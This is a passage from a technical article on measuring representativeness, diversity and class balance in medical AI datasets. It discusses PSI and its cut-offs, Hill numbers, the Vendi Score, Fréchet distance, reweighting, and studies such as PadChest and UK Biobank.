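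Each time a new batch arrived, the researchers compared all patients to the 2020 US census, and compared patients who tested positive for COVID-19 to the cumulative case counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Both comparisons covered age, sex, race, ethnicity, and race and ethnicity combined.

The match on age stayed roughly constant. On sex, the full collection resembled the census more closely than the positive patients resembled the CDC's cases, and this gap widened slightly as the proportion of men grew. On race, the two matches became almost equally close in August 2022, though Black patients made up a much larger share of the repository than of either reference. On ethnicity, the match with the census was much closer.

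Some of these results reflect the reference data more than the repository. The CDC had no race recorded for over 30% of its cases and no ethnicity for over 40%, while MIDRC lacked race for about 10% of its patients, so the distance partly measures a difference in record-keeping. CDC figures also count some people more than once, and the census poorly represents the patients whom hospitals scan.

The researchers also summed only over categories that had patients in both distributions. That avoids a calculation problem with the separate terms, but a group absent from the repository then adds nothing of its own to the distance. The full formula would add half the group's population share multiplied by the logarithm of 2. Anyone who adopts the method should keep that term or list the empty groups separately.

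### Testing PSI on US cancer registries

Published statistics usually give counts per group rather than individual records, and all the measures above except the exact Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic can be calculated from such counts. In *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether PSI is useful for this purpose. They used counts of US cancer patients by age, sex and cancer site from SEER, a national collection of cancer registries, for 2000 and for each year from 2015 to 2020, with more than 240,000 patients a year. They expected little change between consecutive years and a clear change since 2000. For comparison, they ran chi-squared tests on the same pairs of years, with a strict correction for the number of tests, and calculated Cramér's V, which measures the size of a difference from 0 to 1.

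The chi-squared tests were significant for most pairs, but Cramér's V was only 0.01 to 0.09. PSI ranged from below 0.01 to 2.96, with the highest score for age in 2000 compared with 2016. Using the usual cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25, Lu and colleagues concluded that PSI had detected moderate to significant changes since 2000 without flagging trivial ones.

That conclusion does not hold, because their scores are a hundred times too high for those cut-offs. They entered percentages into the formula, but the cut-offs are meant for proportions. For patients aged 75 to 79, for example, they multiplied the logarithm term by a difference of 3.15 instead of 0.0315. The corrected top score is 0.03, so every score in the study is well below 0.1. Their Cramér's V results support the correction. For two samples of similar size, V² is roughly a quarter of PSI, so a PSI of 0.03 corresponds to a V of about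 0.09, the highest value they found. The scores for cancer site have another problem, which is that the five groups' shares add up to about 174% in 2000 and so do not form a distribution.

The corrected result is still informative because it shows that the share of patients aged 75 to 79 fell by nearly a quarter between 2000 and 2016, from 13.6% to 10.5% (a representation ratio of 0.77). A developer who looked only at the PSI of 0.03 would conclude that nothing had changed. Lu and colleagues also point out that no correction lets PSI detect a kind of patient who is missing from both the dataset and the reference.

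### Where the cut-offs come from and how they fail

The PSI cut-offs have little support. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who gave them as part of an example. In his example, a bank need do nothing if the PSI is below 0.10, should investigate if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild its model if it is above 0.25. Becker and colleagues' card for PSI puts the upper cut-off at 0.2, though they stress that nobody has established thresholds for their metrics in general.

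Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets at each of several sizes and counted how often PSI reached 0.25. The population had not changed in half of the scenarios and had shifted by a true PSI of 0.1 in the others.

| Records | No shift, 5 groups | No shift, 10 groups | Shift of 0.1, 5 groups | Shift of 0.1, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
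| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Potgieter and colleagues criticise both ends of the table, but the false alarms at the top are the more serious problem. A true shift of 0.1 is only at the edge of Lewis's middle range, so it shouldn't trigger the highest alarm in a large sample.

The false alarms follow from a simple relationship. When nothing has changed, PSI multiplied by the number of records follows approximately a chi-squared distribution, whose average is the number of groups minus one. If the reference is itself a sample, its size matters too. With *B* groups, *n* records in the dataset and *m* in the reference sample, chance alone therefore produces an average PSI of about

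$$(B - 1)\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

Even when records are drawn from the intended population, sampling variation alone produces a population stability index (PSI) above zero. With ten groups, 50 records and an exactly known population, the average is about 0.18, most of the way to the alarm threshold. With ten age bands, 5,000 records and a reference sample of 400 patients, it is about 0.024, so a measured PSI of 0.03 would be little more than noise. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) also reports that the critical value of PSI falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups.

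A p-value takes sample size into account but has the opposite defect. If a dataset has 51% men and the population 50%, chi-squared is 0.0004 times the number of records. With 1,000 records the difference is far from significant. With 10,000 it is just significant at the usual 5% level, and with 100,000 the p-value is below one in a billion. The imbalance is the same in all three cases, and it is hard to imagine a model for which it would matter.

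Potgieter and colleagues propose asking whether any group's share has moved by more than a tolerable amount, called δ. They divide chi-squared by the number of records and compare the result with two limits, calculated from δ, the sample size and the number of groups, that separate acceptable, doubtful and unacceptable differences. The idea suits clinical data well, but their recommended way of setting δ does not, because they tie it to the random error of a share, which shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10,000 records and 20 equal groups, a difference goes from acceptable to doubtful when each group shifts by only about 15 records, or 0.15 percentage points. For a clinical dataset, it would be better to set δ from the medical question, for instance by allowing the share of patients over 85 to be off by at most one percentage point.

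### Choice of bins and empty categories

A developer has to divide continuous variables such as age into bands before calculating PSI or chi-squared, and the choice of bands can hide a mismatch. Suppose 60% of the patients in the clinic's dataset are under 50 and 20% are aged 50 to 69, while the true figures are 40% each, and the older bands match the clinic. PSI with four bands is 0.22. With two bands, under 70 and 70 and over, both shares are correct and PSI is 0. The developer should therefore base the bands on medical differences and fix them before looking at the result.

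Very fine bands can also make PSI infinite, because the formula divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero when a band has no patients in one of the two distributions. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports 1,800 simulated comparisons. In each, the researchers drew 1,000 values from one bell curve and between 50 and 1,000 from another, and let standard software choose the bands. PSI was finite in only four of the comparisons. To avoid this, they add a small amount, one divided by the total number of patients in both samples, to each share inside the logarithm.

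This adjustment makes PSI finite, but the result can be misleadingly low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients in a reference sample are 85 or over, but none of 1,000 in the dataset are. Ordinary PSI is infinite. With the adjustment, the missing group contributes 0.01 × ln 21, or 0.03, which is below every common cut-off. The Jensen-Shannon distance is also small, at 0.06. The model would be untested on these patients, and only the representation ratio of 0 shows this clearly. Developers should therefore list empty groups before calculating any summary score.

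### Comparing many variables at once

All the calculations so far treat one variable at a time. A dataset can match the population on age and on sex and still have hardly any old women. Cabitza and colleagues therefore proposed a measure for whole records, the degree of correspondence, written Ψ. The method matches each record in the smaller dataset with the most similar record in the larger one, replaces the larger dataset's record with its match, and measures how much this changes the pattern of distances between records. Repeating the procedure on resampled data gives a p-value, which is Ψ.

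They tried Ψ on 417 knee MRI scans drawn at random from a collection of 1,370, after reducing each scan to ten numbers. Ψ was 0.74, 0.87 or 1.00, depending on the distance measure. Testing the ten numbers separately gave an average p-value of 0.50. They took the higher values of Ψ as a sign that it detects similarity better than the separate tests.

The test is weak, though, because a random sample ought to match its source. It doesn't show whether Ψ would detect a biased sample. Cabitza and colleagues also describe Ψ as the probability that two datasets come from the same population, but it is a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much difference if they do. A high Ψ may only mean that the sample is too small to reveal a difference, and in a very large sample a trivial difference can push Ψ close to 0.

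Another approach is to train a model to predict which of two datasets a record comes from. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the datasets are hard to tell apart. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* used this method to compare emergency department visits in 2016 and 2017 with those in the following six years. The AUC was 0.70, so the later visits were recognisably different. PSI for single variables showed where the visits differed. The PSI for the reason for the visit was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, while the PSI for age stayed below 0.02, even though the average patient was 1.7 years older by the end.

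### Whether samples need to be representative

Some epidemiologists dispute that a sample should match the population. In *Why representativeness should be avoided* (2013), Kenneth Rothman, John Gallacher and Elizabeth Hatch argue that scientists learn how nature works from controlled comparisons, and that a sample in the population's proportions often makes such comparisons worse. Laboratory biologists use mice that are as alike as possible, rather than a random sample of the world's mice, so that only the treatment differs. Researchers who want to know whether a drug works differently in old people need plenty of old people, whatever their share of the population. Rothman and colleagues accept that representative samples are necessary when the aim is to describe a population, as in an opinion poll or a survey of how common a disease is.

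Shah Ebrahim and George Davey Smith replied in the same journal with *Should we always deliberately be non-representative?* Lu and colleagues cite their commentary for the point that poor representativeness can bias associations as well as descriptions. As an invented example, suppose half of a town's 1,000 people exercise, half have a degree, and the two are unrelated. If 10% of people with at least one of these traits join a study, and 2% of people with neither do, the study will include 25 people with both, 25 who only exercise, 25 who only have a degree and 5 with neither. In the study, 50% of graduates exercise, compared with 83% of the others, which is a strong link that doesn't exist in the town.

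In another reply, Ellen Nohr and Jørn Olsen take a position between the two. As Lu and colleagues summarise it, a study of causes does not need a representative sample, but researchers must still assess representativeness before applying its results to other people.

How closely a clinical model's training data must match the intended population depends on the kind of output the model gives. An estimate that a patient has a 20% risk describes how often something happens among similar patients, and even Rothman and colleagues want representative data for that purpose. A model that only detects broken bones on X-rays relies on a relationship between image and fracture that should be much the same everywhere, so it can tolerate more mismatch, provided the data have coverage.

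### UK Biobank and reweighting

UK Biobank, a research collection of health data and biological samples, is the best-known test of this argument. It invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 and recruited some 500,000, or 5.5%. Fry and colleagues (2017) compared the volunteers with the general population. The volunteers lived in less deprived areas, smoked less and were less often obese. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% lower among male volunteers than among men in the general population, and 56% lower among female volunteers than among women in the general population. A mortality model well calibrated on these volunteers would predict little more than half the true risk for men of that age in the general population.

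Fry and colleagues considered the collection unsuitable for estimating how common diseases are, but still useful for studying links between risk factors and disease because it is so large and its members are so varied. This is close to Rothman's view. Van Alten and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, found that the links can be wrong too. They compared 21 associations between demographic variables in the collection with the same associations in census data for the people UK Biobank had invited. Some were reversed. For example, older volunteers reported better health than younger ones, whereas older people in the census reported worse health.

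Reweighting tries to repair this by making scarce people count for more. In its simplest form, each record's weight is the inverse of its group's representation ratio:

$$w_g = \frac{q_g}{p_g}$$

In the subset with 4,000 men and 1,000 women, each woman's record gets a weight of 2.5 and each man's 0.625, so that both sexes count equally. In the earlier example, a model that misses more infarctions in women reaches a sensitivity of 84% on mostly male test patients. If those patients are weighted to match a hospital where half of the infarction patients are women, the measured sensitivity falls to 75%, which is what the model would achieve at that hospital.

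Van Alten and colleagues used several census variables together to estimate each volunteer's chance of taking part, then weighted each volunteer by the inverse of that chance. This removed 87% of the bias on average but reduced precision, leaving the weighted collection with only as much information as a random sample 32% of its size.

Reweighting works best when the designers of a study chose the imbalance. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention a US health survey that deliberately recruited extra Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then used weights to restore the national proportions. Its designers knew each person's chance of selection. With volunteers, researchers have to estimate that chance from recorded traits, so bias from unrecorded reasons for not taking part remains. Weighting cannot make up for a group with no records. Weighting a test set changes the estimate of a model's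 performance but not the model, which remains just as poor at detecting infarctions in women.

### Experiments on the mix of patients

Researchers can test whether a mismatch in the training data harms a model by varying the mix of patients and measuring performance for each group. Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) did this with two large public collections of chest X-rays in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to recognise 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart, on sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, and tested them on each sex separately. The networks performed worse on whichever sex was scarce in the training data. Even when that sex made up a quarter of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than after balanced training.

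Rolf and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, offered a formula for such results. They model the error for group *g* as

$$L_g = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{a}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{b}} + \delta_g$$

The first term shrinks as the group's own records, *n_g*, increase. The second shrinks as the total number of records, *n*, increases, whichever group they come from. The third is error that more data won't remove, for example because the disease is harder to see in that group. The mix of patients affects only the first term. If a heart attack looks much the same in men and women, the error falls mainly with the total number of records, and a ratio of 0.4 may do little harm.

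The formula also gives the best mix for a fixed number of records. Suppose that *σ* and *a* are the same for all groups and the aim is the lowest average error over the population. Each group's share of the dataset should then be proportional to

$$q_g^{1/(a+1)}$$

If the first term is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's number of records (*a* = 0.5), a group that makes up 10% of patients should supply about 19% of the training data. Compared with a proportional sample, this lowers the first term by 27% for the minority, raises it by 5% for everyone else, and lowers the average by about 3%. So even a developer who cares only about average performance should not copy the population's proportions exactly. The ideal representation ratio for the minority is 1.9, and a dataset with a PSI of 0 would do slightly worse on average.

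Later experiments found that the effect of the mix varies. Petersen and colleagues (2022) trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI scans, using training data with different proportions of men and women. A simple model that used measured volumes of brain regions performed the same regardless of the mix. A neural network that took the scans themselves as input generally improved for both sexes when the training data contained more women.

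Weng and colleagues (2023) re-examined the two chest X-ray collections to find out why models performed differently for men and women. They accounted for some patients having many more images than others, and reduced the influence of wrong labels. Imbalance explained only part of the differences, and both the size of the gap and which sex had better results varied strongly between the collections. Cropping the breasts out of the images did not close the gap. They concluded that most of it came from features of the particular datasets, not from anatomy. If women have a representation ratio of 0.4 in a developer's dataset, adding women is therefore a sensible first step, but the model may still perform worse for them. The next place to look is how hospitals selected, recorded and labelled their images.

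## Measuring how varied the records are

All the measures in the previous section compare a dataset with a population, so a developer needs population figures to use them. These may be unavailable. For example, a developer may not find a published breakdown of a country's ECG recordings by machine. The developer can still measure how much the records differ from one another, including whether they come from one machine or ten and whether they show a disease in many forms or only one.

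### Ranges, and a patient aged 300

For a quantity such as age, the simplest measure of variety is the range, the highest value minus the lowest. Becker and colleagues report an age range of 298 years for PTB-XL because their software treated 300 as a real age. The dataset's creators had replaced the ages of the very oldest patients with 300, since a rare age can identify a person.

The code also inflates the standard deviation of age, which measures how far patients typically are from the average. In PTB-XL it is 32 years. If the true figure were 17 years around an average age of 60, giving 1.3% of the records an age of 300 would raise it to 32. The interquartile range, the gap between the youngest and oldest quarters of patients, would barely change. Deleting the coded records would remove the oldest patients, whom many datasets lack, so it is better to keep them in an open-ended top age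 band.

Even a correct range depends on only two patients, those with the lowest and highest values. A dataset of 5,000 people in their sixties, one toddler and one 95-year-old has an age range of more than 90 years.

### Hill numbers: how many types the dataset effectively has

Device models and hospitals have no highest or lowest value, but developers can count them. A plain count is misleading if nearly all the records come from one device. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and in 1973 M. O. Hill proposed a family of measures that solves it.

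Suppose we draw a record at random, put it back and draw another. The chance that both are of the same type is the sum of *p_i*², where *p_i* is the share of records of type *i*. With *R* equally common types, that chance is 1/*R*, so a dataset in which the chance is *c* is as varied as one with 1/*c* equally common types. In the PTB-XL subset with 4,000 men and 1,000 women, the chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The subset is therefore as varied by sex as one with 1/0.68 = 1.47 equally common types, which is the value that Becker and colleagues report.

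The general formula starts from the rarity of a type, 1/*p_i*. If there are *R* equally common types, every record has rarity *R*. The Hill number is the average rarity of the records, and its order *q* sets the kind of average:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i \left(\frac{1}{p_i}\right)^{1-q}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}} = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

Rare types count less as the order *q* increases. At order 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, which equals the number of types. Order 2 gives the calculation with two random draws. At order 1 the formula would divide by zero, but as *q* approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ *p_i* ln *p_i*). As *q* grows without limit, only the largest share matters.

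| Dataset | *q* = 0 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 2 | *q* = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 men and 1,000 women | 2 | 1.65 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| One device with 90% of recordings, ten with 1% each | 11 | 1.74 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Chest-pain clinic, proportional sample by age band | 4 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.50 |
| The same sample without patients aged 85 and over | 3 | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.48 |
| Chest-pain clinic, even sample by age band | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

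In the second row, the Hill number for devices is eleven or barely more than one, depending on the order *q*, so it means little unless the developer also reports *q*.

The Hill number for device type is 5.59 in the full PTB-XL, which includes 11 types. It falls to 1.00 in the subset from a single device, but only to 5.13 and 5.04 in the other two subsets. The measure therefore responds to the restriction to one device and hardly at all to the other changes.

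The Hill number is highest when all types have equal shares, whatever their shares in the real population. The even sample from the chest-pain clinic reaches the maximum of 4, although it represents the clinic's patients poorly. Removing the oldest patients from the proportional sample lowers the order-2 value only from 2.81 to 2.75. A developer who tries to maximise this number can therefore move the dataset away from the target population, and a developer who relies on it to detect problems can miss the loss of a whole age band. Becker and colleagues note on their card for the measure that a preference for equal shares may be undesirable.

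Hill numbers also treat any two types as equally different. Schiller made all 11 types of device in PTB-XL, but the result would still be 5.59 if each type came from a different manufacturer.

### The Vendi Score: how alike the records are

Hill numbers don't work for the recordings themselves, because no two heart tracings are exactly the same, so every tracing would be its own type. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, replaced the types with a similarity function. The user chooses a function that gives identical records a similarity of 1 and completely different ones 0. The computer then fills a table *K* with the similarity of every pair among the *n* records, divides the table by *n*, and calculates its eigenvalues, λ. Each eigenvalue gives the weight of one independent pattern in the table. They add up to 1, so we can treat them like the shares of types:

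$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

For two ECGs with a similarity of *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. If *s* is 0.6, they are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is 1.65. This equals the Hill number of order 1 for the subset with four men to every woman, because that subset would have the same eigenvalues if all men counted as identical, all women as identical, and men and women as completely different. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this link to Hill numbers of every order *q*.

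The Vendi score runs from 1, when all records are identical, to *n*, the number of records, when all are completely dissimilar. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a dataset with a score of *v* is as diverse as *v* completely dissimilar samples.

That reading depends entirely on the similarity function, which doesn't separate useful differences from noise. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 copies of one ECG, each with its own random interference that reduces the similarity between any two copies to 0.5. The Vendi Score is 63, as if the dataset contained 63 completely different heartbeats. With 10,000 such copies, it is 200. The order-2 version gives 4 in both cases, which is still too high but stable. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score together with a measure of quality.

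Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found that the score also grows with sample size on ordinary photographs. With cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, it had almost settled by 5,000 images. With a Gaussian function, another common choice, it was still rising at 20,000, roughly the largest sample for which the calculation is practical. They proved that the order-2 version settles for every function of this kind. A developer who compares the full PTB-XL with a subset of 5,000 should therefore draw samples of equal size from both.

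A high score can also have several causes. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, distinguish the number of groups in a dataset, how evenly the records are spread over them, and how far apart the groups are. They built series of datasets in which only one of these properties changed, and checked whether 21 measures ranked the datasets correctly. No measure responded to only one property, so a rise in the Vendi Score may mean that the dataset gained a new kind of record, or only that its records became more evenly spread over the existing kinds. On simulated data, six measures ranked the datasets nearly perfectly for all three properties. None did so on Wikipedia sentences, though the Vendi Score was among the better measures, and results for some measures changed with the network that turned the sentences into numbers. Nobody has run this benchmark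 on medical records.

### Alpha: variety within each class

A dataset can be very varied overall and still contain a single kind of infarction. Couch and two colleagues addressed this with a measure from ecology. In Couch, Arnaout and Arnaout (2024), in *Beyond Size and Class Balance*, the calculation starts with how ordinary each record is, meaning its average similarity to all records, including itself. If *Z* is the table of similarities, the ordinariness of record *i* is (*Zp*)_i, the sum of its similarities weighted by the records' shares. The similarity-sensitive Hill number is

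$$D_q^Z = \left(\sum_i p_i \,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

Each of the two ECGs with a similarity of 0.6 has an ordinariness of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so their diversity is 1/0.8 = 1.25 at every order. The Vendi Score for the same pair was 1.65, so values from the two methods are not interchangeable.

The next step is to apply the formula within each target class and combine the results into one figure for the dataset, *A*, or "big alpha". At order 1, *A* is the effective number of classes multiplied by the average effective number of distinct records per class. With two equally large classes, each containing two records with a similarity of 0.6, *A* is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. In one of the researchers' examples, 128 chest X-rays were spread almost evenly over four classes, giving 3.96 effective classes. *A* was only 4.97, because most of the X-rays were very similar according to the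 researchers' similarity function.

Couch and colleagues tested whether *A* predicts how well a model learns. They drew 4,599 subsets from seven collections of medical images, including tissue slides, CT scans, chest X-rays and heart ultrasound. The subsets had between 64 and 2,048 images and deliberately different class balances. They trained the same type of network on each subset and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged across classes. They calculated how much of the variation in accuracy each measure explained, after accounting for image size, colour and the number of classes.

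| Measure of the training subset | Variation in balanced accuracy explained |
|---|---|
| *A* at order 0 | 67% |
| *A* at order 1 | 61% |
| Class balance | 54% |
| Number of images | 37% |
| *A* at order 1 and number of images together | 79% |
| Class balance and number of images together | 74% |

Accuracy was a median of 8% higher for subsets with the largest *A* at order 0 than for those with the most images. Variety measured across the whole subset, ignoring the classes, predicted accuracy less well, which supports the idea that each class needs to be varied.

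Part of the advantage arises because *A* already includes class balance. Once the number of images is known, *A* explains only five percentage points more than class balance does. The researchers tested each model on images from the same collection as its training data, so the experiment can't show whether *A* predicts performance at another hospital. They also compared existing subsets and did not try to raise *A* in a dataset.

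### The Fréchet distance, which needs a reference set

The Fréchet distance measures how far apart two sets of images are. A trained network first converts every image in both sets into a list of numbers, called features. The calculation then uses only the average of each feature, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the features vary and move together:

$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

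With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the dataset has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reference has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the result is 1 + 1 = 2. A value near 0 means that the dataset resembles the reference, even if both have little variety. The measure is therefore similar to the population comparisons in the previous section, but its reference is a set of images instead of a table of percentages.

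The usual version, the Fréchet Inception Distance, takes its features from a network trained on everyday photographs. Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, found that such features capture anatomy poorly. They replaced them with 464 predefined measurements of brightness and texture that radiology researchers already use. In their experiments on MRI and CT scans, FRD was better at detecting images from a different source and agreed more closely with how well models performed on translated images. It was also more stable with small samples.

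### The PadChest experiment

Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, tested several of these measures on the task of detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They used 108,076 images from PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Spain with two makes of scanner, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. They held back a fifth of the images for testing and trained the same type of network on five versions of the rest: all the images, only those of women, only those of men, only those from Philips scanners, and only those from Imaging Dynamics scanners.

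| Training set | Images | With pneumothorax | Vendi Score (network features) | Fréchet distance to test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 |
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 |
| Philips | 43,047 | 270 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics | 43,413 | 36 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 |

The researchers ranked the five training sets by each measure and compared each ranking with the ranking by AUC, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The Philips images had the highest Vendi Score but the second-lowest AUC, and the correlation for this version of the score was 0.1. It was 0.3 when similarity was based on raw pixels and 0 when it was based on the outlines in the image. The correlation was 0.4 for variety in the patients' recorded age, sex, scanner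 and X-ray view, and 0.7 for the Fréchet distance. It was 0.8 for variety of meaning in the radiology reports, but the values of that measure were so close that they all rounded to 0.52.

These correlations come from only five training sets, and a random order would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The Fréchet distance also had an advantage because its reference was the test set. The test set was a random part of the same collection, so the full training set was bound to be closest to it. Counting the pneumothorax cases gives a correlation of 0.5, higher than any image or patient measure that uses no reference.

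The PadChest results also show how much the Vendi Score depends on the similarity function. For the full training set, the score was 2.96 when the X-rays were compared by pixels and 28.49 when they were compared by outlines, equivalent to about 3 and 28 completely different images. In a second experiment on handwritten digits that software had made thinner or thicker, the pixel-based score was almost three times as high for the thin digits as for the thick ones, while the outline-based score was slightly higher for the thick ones.

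Sourget and colleagues also interviewed a radiology resident about what makes a collection of X-rays diverse. The resident named the scanner first, because manufacturers process images differently and this changes their texture. The resident said that men and women differ more in how often they have a disease than in how it looks on an X-ray. This is one trainee's opinion, but the Fréchet distances are consistent with it, since both single-scanner sets were much further from the test set than the single-sex sets.

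Adding scanners to the training data does not guarantee that a model will perform well on each of them. The model trained on both scanners had an AUC of 0.796 on the whole test set, but only 0.636 on the Philips images and 0.525 on the Imaging Dynamics images. The AUC was higher on the whole set because 74 of the 77 test images with pneumothorax came from the Philips scanner, although each scanner supplied about half of the test set. A model that recognised only the make of scanner would reach an AUC of 0.73 on this test set.

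The researchers found the shortcut by tracking the probability the model assigned to the correct answer for each test image during training. Three pneumothorax cases had notably low probabilities, and all three came from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. A model trained without images from this scanner ranked them better, with an AUC of 0.666 against 0.525. Three cases are very few, but the original model also separated the scanners among thousands of images without pneumothorax. Adding the second scanner made the training set more varied, but it also let the model rely on differences between scanners instead of learning the disease.

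In the alpha study, Couch and colleagues found that variety predicts performance quite well, but in the PadChest study, Sourget and colleagues found that it mostly doesn't. One likely reason is that the PadChest measures covered the whole training set. Only 0.35% of those images show a pneumothorax, so the scores almost entirely reflect variation among the other X-rays. Couch and colleagues measured variety within each class, and their measure also predicted performance less well when they applied it to the whole dataset. They also compared thousands of small subsets, where an extra distinct image may improve the model much more than it would among 86,000. They chose these subsets at random within each class, whereas Sourget and colleagues separated the images by sex and scanner, which also changed the number of pneumothorax cases.

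### What happens when developers add hospitals or datasets

Results from other recent studies range from clear gains to clear losses. *BiomechGPT* (2025) describes a language model that interprets recordings of human movement. Its developers trained one version on recordings from several cameras and another on these plus recordings from a single camera. Adding the single-camera recordings strongly improved performance on three of ten clinical tasks and left it about the same on the rest.

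That comparison mixes the effects of variety and size, because the second version also had more data. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) separates them. The researchers trained a model to trace the brain's nerve fibres, using scans of 20 people from either one site or six. The overlap with the correct fibres, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 64.5 with six sites and 62.7 with one. The gain was about as large for test patients from the single site as for those from elsewhere, but smaller than the usual variation between patients.

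Pooling records from several institutions can bring almost no benefit when the datasets are large. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports that pooling the records of three institutions raised the average AUC of a standard prediction method by only 0.002 compared with training on each institution's own data.

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, on one or two datasets and tested them on a third. The average AUC was 0.695 with two training datasets and 0.702 with one. Training on two datasets gave an AUC 0.048 lower than training on the better one alone, and 0.034 higher than training on the worse one alone. A developer cannot tell which dataset will suit a new hospital without labelled images from that hospital, so pooling protects against choosing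 the worse dataset but performs less well than choosing the better one. On one of the test datasets, every combination scored about 0.5, the level of random guessing.

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reported the most serious losses. A model trained on one collection of breast X-rays had an AUC of 0.737 on that collection's test images. Adding only abnormal images from outside, a way to get more examples of a rare finding, lowered the AUC to 0.644 with one outside source, 0.640 with another and 0.620 with both. Since every outside image was abnormal, a model could learn to recognise the source instead of the abnormality, as in PadChest. A later section describes how to check whether each source contains every class.

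The documentation for *dashi* (2026), a software library for detecting differences between datasets, recommends checking how much the sources overlap before pooling them and accounting for the source when validating the model, because a good average may otherwise hide poor results at individual hospitals. A developer can train the model with and without the new source, then compare the results at each hospital separately, including one that supplied no training data. In PadChest, separate results for each scanner revealed a failure that the overall AUC had hidden.

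## Measuring class balance and deciding whether to change it

Only 0.35% of the PadChest training images showed a pneumothorax, so a model that never reported one would have been right on more than 99% of them. Rare outcomes are normal in medicine, and many developers even out the classes before training. Whether that helps depends on what clinicians will do with the model's output. The first step is to measure how uneven the classes are.

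### Imbalance ratio, imbalance degree and LRID

The imbalance ratio divides the size of the largest class by the size of the smallest:

$$\rho = \frac{\max_c n_c}{\min_c n_c}$$

Here *n_c* is the number of records in class *c*. The ratio is 1 when all classes are the same size, and it has no upper limit. It uses only the sizes of the largest and smallest classes. A dataset with 500 normal recordings, 490 infarctions and 10 cases of hypertrophy therefore has a ratio of 50, the same as one with 500, 10 and 10, even though only the first has plenty of infarctions. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025) lists this loss of detail as the ratio's main weakness.

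An empty class makes the ratio infinite, but software that counts only the classes it finds in the data misses the empty class. With counts of 500, 490 and 0, it reports a ratio of 1.02, so the dataset wrongly appears almost balanced. Developers should therefore take the list of classes from the intended-use statement, not from the data.

The imbalance degree (ID) uses all the classes. It compares their shares, *p*, with equal shares, *b*:

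$$\text{ID} = \frac{d(p,b)}{d(p_m,b)} + (m-1)$$

Here *m* is the number of minority classes, meaning those with less than an equal share. The distribution *p_m* is the most lopsided one with exactly *m* minority classes, and *d* is a distance that the user chooses. One simple choice is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares.

For 500/490/10, the shares are 50%, 49% and 1%, so one class is below a third. The distance to equal shares is 0.323. The most lopsided distribution with one minority class is 0, 1/3 and 2/3, at a distance of 0.333, so the ID is 0.323/0.333 + 0 = 0.97. For 500/10/10, two classes are below a third and the distance to equal shares is 0.628. The most lopsided distribution with two minority classes puts everything in one class, at a distance of 0.667, so the ID is 0.628/0.667 + 1 = 1.94. With the Hellinger distance,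 which compares the square roots of the shares, the IDs are 0.82 and 1.80.

The likelihood-ratio imbalance degree (LRID) comes from a statistical test of whether the records could be a random draw from equally common classes. With *C* classes and *n* records in total,

$$\text{LRID} = 2\sum_{c=1}^{C} n_c \ln\frac{C\,n_c}{n}$$

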